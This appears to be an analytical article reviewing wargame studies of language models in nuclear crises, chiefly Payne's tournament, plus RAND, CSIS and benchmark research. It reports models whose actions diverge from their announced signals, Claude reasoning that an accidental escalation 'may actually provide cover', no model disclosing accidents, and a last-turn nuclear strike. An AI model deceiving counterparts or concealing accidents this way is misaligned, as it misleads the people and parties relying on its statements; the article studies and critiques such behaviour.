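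Both sides moved at the same time. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, and then chose a public signal (what it said it would do) and a private action (what it did). It picked from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on the enemy's cities. Payne gave the models only verbal descriptions of the options but scored each one for analysis, with all-out conventional war at 100, a limited nuclear strike at 450 and strategic nuclear war at 1,000.

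The side that escalated further gained territory from its rival in proportion to the gap in escalation, and a big enough lead won the game. Both sides lost forces as the fighting grew. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something. The mildest action any model chose, a return to pre-crisis positions, accounted for about 7% of actions. The rules may explain much of this, since they gave a losing side little reason to make a concession.

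### How well signals matched actions

Payne counts an action as matching its signal if the two are within 50 points of each other.

| Model | Matched | More aggressive than signaled | Less aggressive than signaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

Claude's signals were more reliable when the stakes were low. Below 200 points, 84% of its actions matched its signals. Between 200 and 500 points, 70% of its actions went further than it had announced, as did 60% of those above 500. Payne reads this as a strategy of earning trust when little is at stake and exploiting it later.

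The scoring probably exaggerates the contrast. A signal of large military exercises (40) followed by a full-scale assault (80) counts as a match, while among the nuclear options a one-step difference between signal and action usually counts as a mismatch. Sorting the results by action also biases them, because a very aggressive action has more room to exceed its signal than to fall short of it.

Rivals also saw each signal only on the following turn, alongside the action it described, so it couldn't warn them. Senders gave up nothing by signaling, and a signal could only build or damage their reputation.

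In one game against Gemini, GPT-5.2 signaled a nuclear threat on turn 18 but carried out only a conventional assault. On turn 19 it signaled a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes and chose that action. Gemini had predicted an all-out conventional effort, based on earlier mismatches between GPT-5.2's signals and actions. Payne describes GPT-5.2 as exploiting its reputation for restraint, but its signal on turn 19 was accurate, and Gemini had no chance to read it in time.

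### Accidents that nobody explained

An accident then turned GPT-5.2's tactical strikes into strategic nuclear war. Under Payne's rules, any action at the nuclear level (125 points or more) had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally moving one to three steps up the ladder. Even announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration counted as a nuclear-level action. Only the side that had the accident was told that the escalation was unintended, while its rival saw just the resulting action.

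This is an implementation error, the kind of mistake that contrite tit-for-tat repairs by having the player at fault accept a round of punishment.

There were 46 accidents across 18 of the 21 games. The prompts invited models to consider revealing them, but no model told its rival that an escalation had been unintended. Some planned to exploit their accidents instead. In one game, Claude reasoned that its accident "may actually provide cover" for deliberate nuclear posturing. Rivals mistook the accidents for deliberate aggression. Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining what others do by their character rather than their circumstances.

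Whether an action that exceeded a rival's signal was likely to be an accident depended on the rival. At the higher levels, Claude exceeded its signals in at least 60% of its actions, and an accident had at most a 15% chance of happening, so no more than about one in four of these surprises could have been accidental. GPT-5.2 exceeded its signals in only 10% of all its actions. Accidents affected about 7% of all actions in the tournament, so if GPT-5.2 had its share of them, a sudden jump by GPT-5.2 was quite likely to be an accident. Au and Nau's program treats a surprising move as an accident only if the other player has been predictable, so it would have distinguished between the two.

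No model explained an accident, so the games can't show whether a rival would have believed the explanation. A statement alone would have required no sacrifice, so it would have deserved little trust. A player could have backed it up by de-escalating on the next turn and losing some territory.

People in a similar position did at least think of explaining. The Davis Center at Harvard describes a simulation called Red Horizon in which players faced a 50-second countdown to a missile launch. Among their first questions were whether Russia and China could see it and how to signal that it was an error. This is an anecdote from one session, and it doesn't show that the players found a message the other side would believe.

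### Threats, compliance and credibility

Payne counted 285 conditional threats, of the form "if you do this, we will do that". The rival de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of them. Actual nuclear-level actions were no more effective: the rival de-escalated 25% of the time.

Payne's count shows that rivals backed down 27% of the time after a threat, which doesn't mean that deterrence failed the other 73% of the time. A threat to respond if the rival uses nuclear weapons has worked if the rival stays where it is, but Payne counts that as a failure. Making a rival back down is also harder than stopping it from going further. Myerson's subtraction also requires the share of rivals that would have backed down without a threat, which the count doesn't include. If that share was 10%, the threats helped a good deal, but if it was 27%, they had no effect on how often rivals backed down.

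Payne also concludes that high mutual credibility sped up escalation instead of preventing it. The evidence comes from the three games in which a model played itself.

| Game | Credibility of both sides | Nuclear escalation began | Game ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude against itself | High | Turn 4 | Turn 7 |
| GPT-5.2 against itself | High | Turn 6 | Turn 40 |
| Gemini against itself | Low | Turn 1 | Turn 9 |

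Payne's explanation is that credibility makes a player's behavior predictable, and the effect depends on what opponents predict. Each copy of Claude expected the other to carry out its threats, which was a reason to escalate further rather than wait, because the rules penalize the side that escalates less. Opponents rated GPT-5.2's resolve highly credible more often than any other model's, but its reputation was for restraint. It reliably held back in games without a deadline, and opponents escalated against it.

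This fits Myerson's account, in which an adversary has to believe in both resolve and restraint. Claude's rivals had reason to believe only in its resolve, while GPT-5.2's rivals had reason to believe only in its restraint. But the three games are very weak evidence that credibility itself speeds up escalation. The pair with low credibility went nuclear soonest, and one of the two pairs with high credibility never went beyond nuclear signaling in 40 turns. The games also used different scenarios.

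### Deadlines and the last turn

Nine of the games had no deadline beyond a general limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. If neither side had gained a winning lead by the deadline, whoever held more territory won. Half of these 12 games ended well before the deadline. The results reversed when games in which a model played itself were excluded.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
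|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

A deadline hardly changed Claude's behavior. The average score of its actions was 187 without one and 198 with one. GPT-5.2's average rose from 78 to 200, and opponents that had learned to expect restraint were unprepared. On the final turn of a race for mineral rights, GPT-5.2 noted that it was behind and had no turns left to recover, then used a nuclear weapon and won.

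The same reasoning breaks down cooperation in a repeated game with a known last round. Payne suggests that safety training gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation but not an absolute limit, though nobody outside OpenAI can check this.

The deadline in Payne's games reduced the number of future turns the models had to consider, but it didn't limit their time to decide. On every turn they went through the same stages of assessment and prediction with no clock running, whether the game had 12 turns left or 40. They never faced anything comparable to the 50 seconds that players had in Red Horizon. A test of haste would have to cut a model's reasoning short or make it act before all its evidence had arrived.

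Even the effect of the story's deadline is uncertain, because the scenarios with deadlines also had higher stakes. In one, the models were told that whichever side struck first would probably survive, and in another that all options had to be considered despite the nuclear taboo. The samples are also tiny. If deadlines made no difference, changes as large as Claude's and GPT-5.2's would each still occur about 6% of the time. The two results also aren't independent, because games between the two models count toward both.

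### People commanding automated forces

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) reports a wargame in which people commanded automated forces. Its lead author, Yuna Wong, describes the game's future setting in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all four countries had autonomous weapons.

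The players tried to show resolve and commitment by giving their systems more or less autonomy. This resembles an automated nuclear threat on a smaller scale, and it has the same weakness, since a rival can't easily see a software setting. The rival can see what the machines do, but the same movement could come from a bold commander or from a cautious one with a fast machine.

Speed caused unintended escalation in the game. Wong says the machines escalated in ways that people didn't expect and couldn't manage. The fighting killed people, and after the first deaths it was "a different game", although her team had wondered beforehand whether robots might destroy one another without anyone caring much. The reaction to deaths may also explain why RAND found that crewed forces might deter better than uncrewed ones, since an attacker that sinks a ship with a crew has to expect a much angrier response.

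RAND calls the study exploratory, and a single wargame can show that an outcome is possible but not how often it would happen. The team also thinks machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially de-escalatory ones. Payne's results are compatible with that, but his study didn't compare the models with people.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, ran a more controlled experiment in 2023. In the experiment, described in *Algorithmic Stability*, 29 people with at least ten years of national security experience responded to a crisis with a nuclear rival. Some received an estimate of the rival's AI capabilities, and others were told that these were unknown. The two groups' choices didn't differ significantly in the opening round. Most players in both groups combined several kinds of pressure, such as diplomatic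 and military measures, but those who didn't know the rival's capabilities talked more about reaching out to it directly.

CSIS takes this as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. But with about 15 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly 50 percentage points or more in how many people chose a given option. It also varied what players knew about the rival's AI and didn't test the effect of how fast the machines acted, which caused the trouble in RAND's game.

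### The model or the setup?

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) found that the escalation in Payne's games does not always appear in other games, though it should if it came from the models. AI players ran two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute, set their own aims, and could describe any move they liked. The crisis stopped short of war, and did so again after the researchers gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons. When they instead told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the crisis escalated to nuclear strikes.

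This suggests that an assigned goal can matter more than the model's general disposition. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they say they can't separate the effect of goals from that of free-form moves. Payne's games differed from theirs in both the goals and the form of the moves.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) collected a much larger sample of about 380,000 responses. They gave eight models the same written scenarios and a fixed list of answers, and asked every question five times with the answers in random order. The scenarios covered arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons as well as crises.

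In crisis scenarios, the share of answers choosing a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, and 27 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly. Every model faced the same questions, so the setup can't explain the differences. But a model's ranking didn't carry over to other subjects. Claude was among the least forceful in crises, yet it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than most.

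Averaged over all models, nuclear threats or use made up 31% of answers when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike had a smaller effect, at most 8 percentage points.

The benchmark's models chose actual nuclear use in under 2% of crisis answers, whereas Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games. His count seems to include every action scored at 450 or more, and two of those only threaten a strike. Part of the gap arises because the benchmark's figure is per answer and Payne's is per game. An average game included about 31 decisions across both sides. If each decision independently carried a 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of all games would include a nuclear strike. The rest of the gap presumably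 comes from rules that rewarded escalation, rivals that kept applying pressure, and differences between model versions.

The benchmark's results on consistency matter most for deterrence. Models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the crisis questions. On 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek did this on 42% of the questions. Even a rival with its own copy of the model couldn't be sure what advice the other side was getting, and that advice would depend partly on chance rather than on what the rival had done. Consistency doesn't guarantee restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model in crises and also chose nuclear use most often.

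Both the randomness and the escalation can be reduced, at least in a small model. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) ran an existing wargame in which one model plays eight countries for 14 simulated days. They used Mistral-7B, which has had little safety training, and ran each version ten times.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
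|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | – |
| Medium randomness setting | 3.96 | 38% |
| Near-zero randomness setting | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against the risk of provoking rivals | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

A 50-word summary of research on escalation helped much less, lowering the score by 8%. The de-escalation instruction also eliminated nuclear actions, which had occurred about six times in ten runs. Escalation still rose during the game under every version. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security work are premature.

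That goes further than one small model and ten runs can support, but the experiment shows that a few words can change behavior as much as many differences between models do. A model's record in one study is therefore a poor guide to how it will act under another organization's instructions.

These results don't show how people would have acted in the same crises. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to compare with, and nobody has records of leaders fighting a nuclear war. In the closest comparison, *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues gave language models and 107 national security experts a fictional US–China crisis with no nuclear options. As Jensen and colleagues summarize it, the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their responses shifted with changes to the scenario.

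Lower escalation doesn't necessarily mean better deterrence. Elbaum and Panter didn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a country that gave in to every demand would have scored very well. They also gave the same instruction to all eight countries. A government that gave the instruction only to its own system might end up like GPT-5.2 in Payne's games without deadlines, where rivals learned that it would hold back and took advantage.
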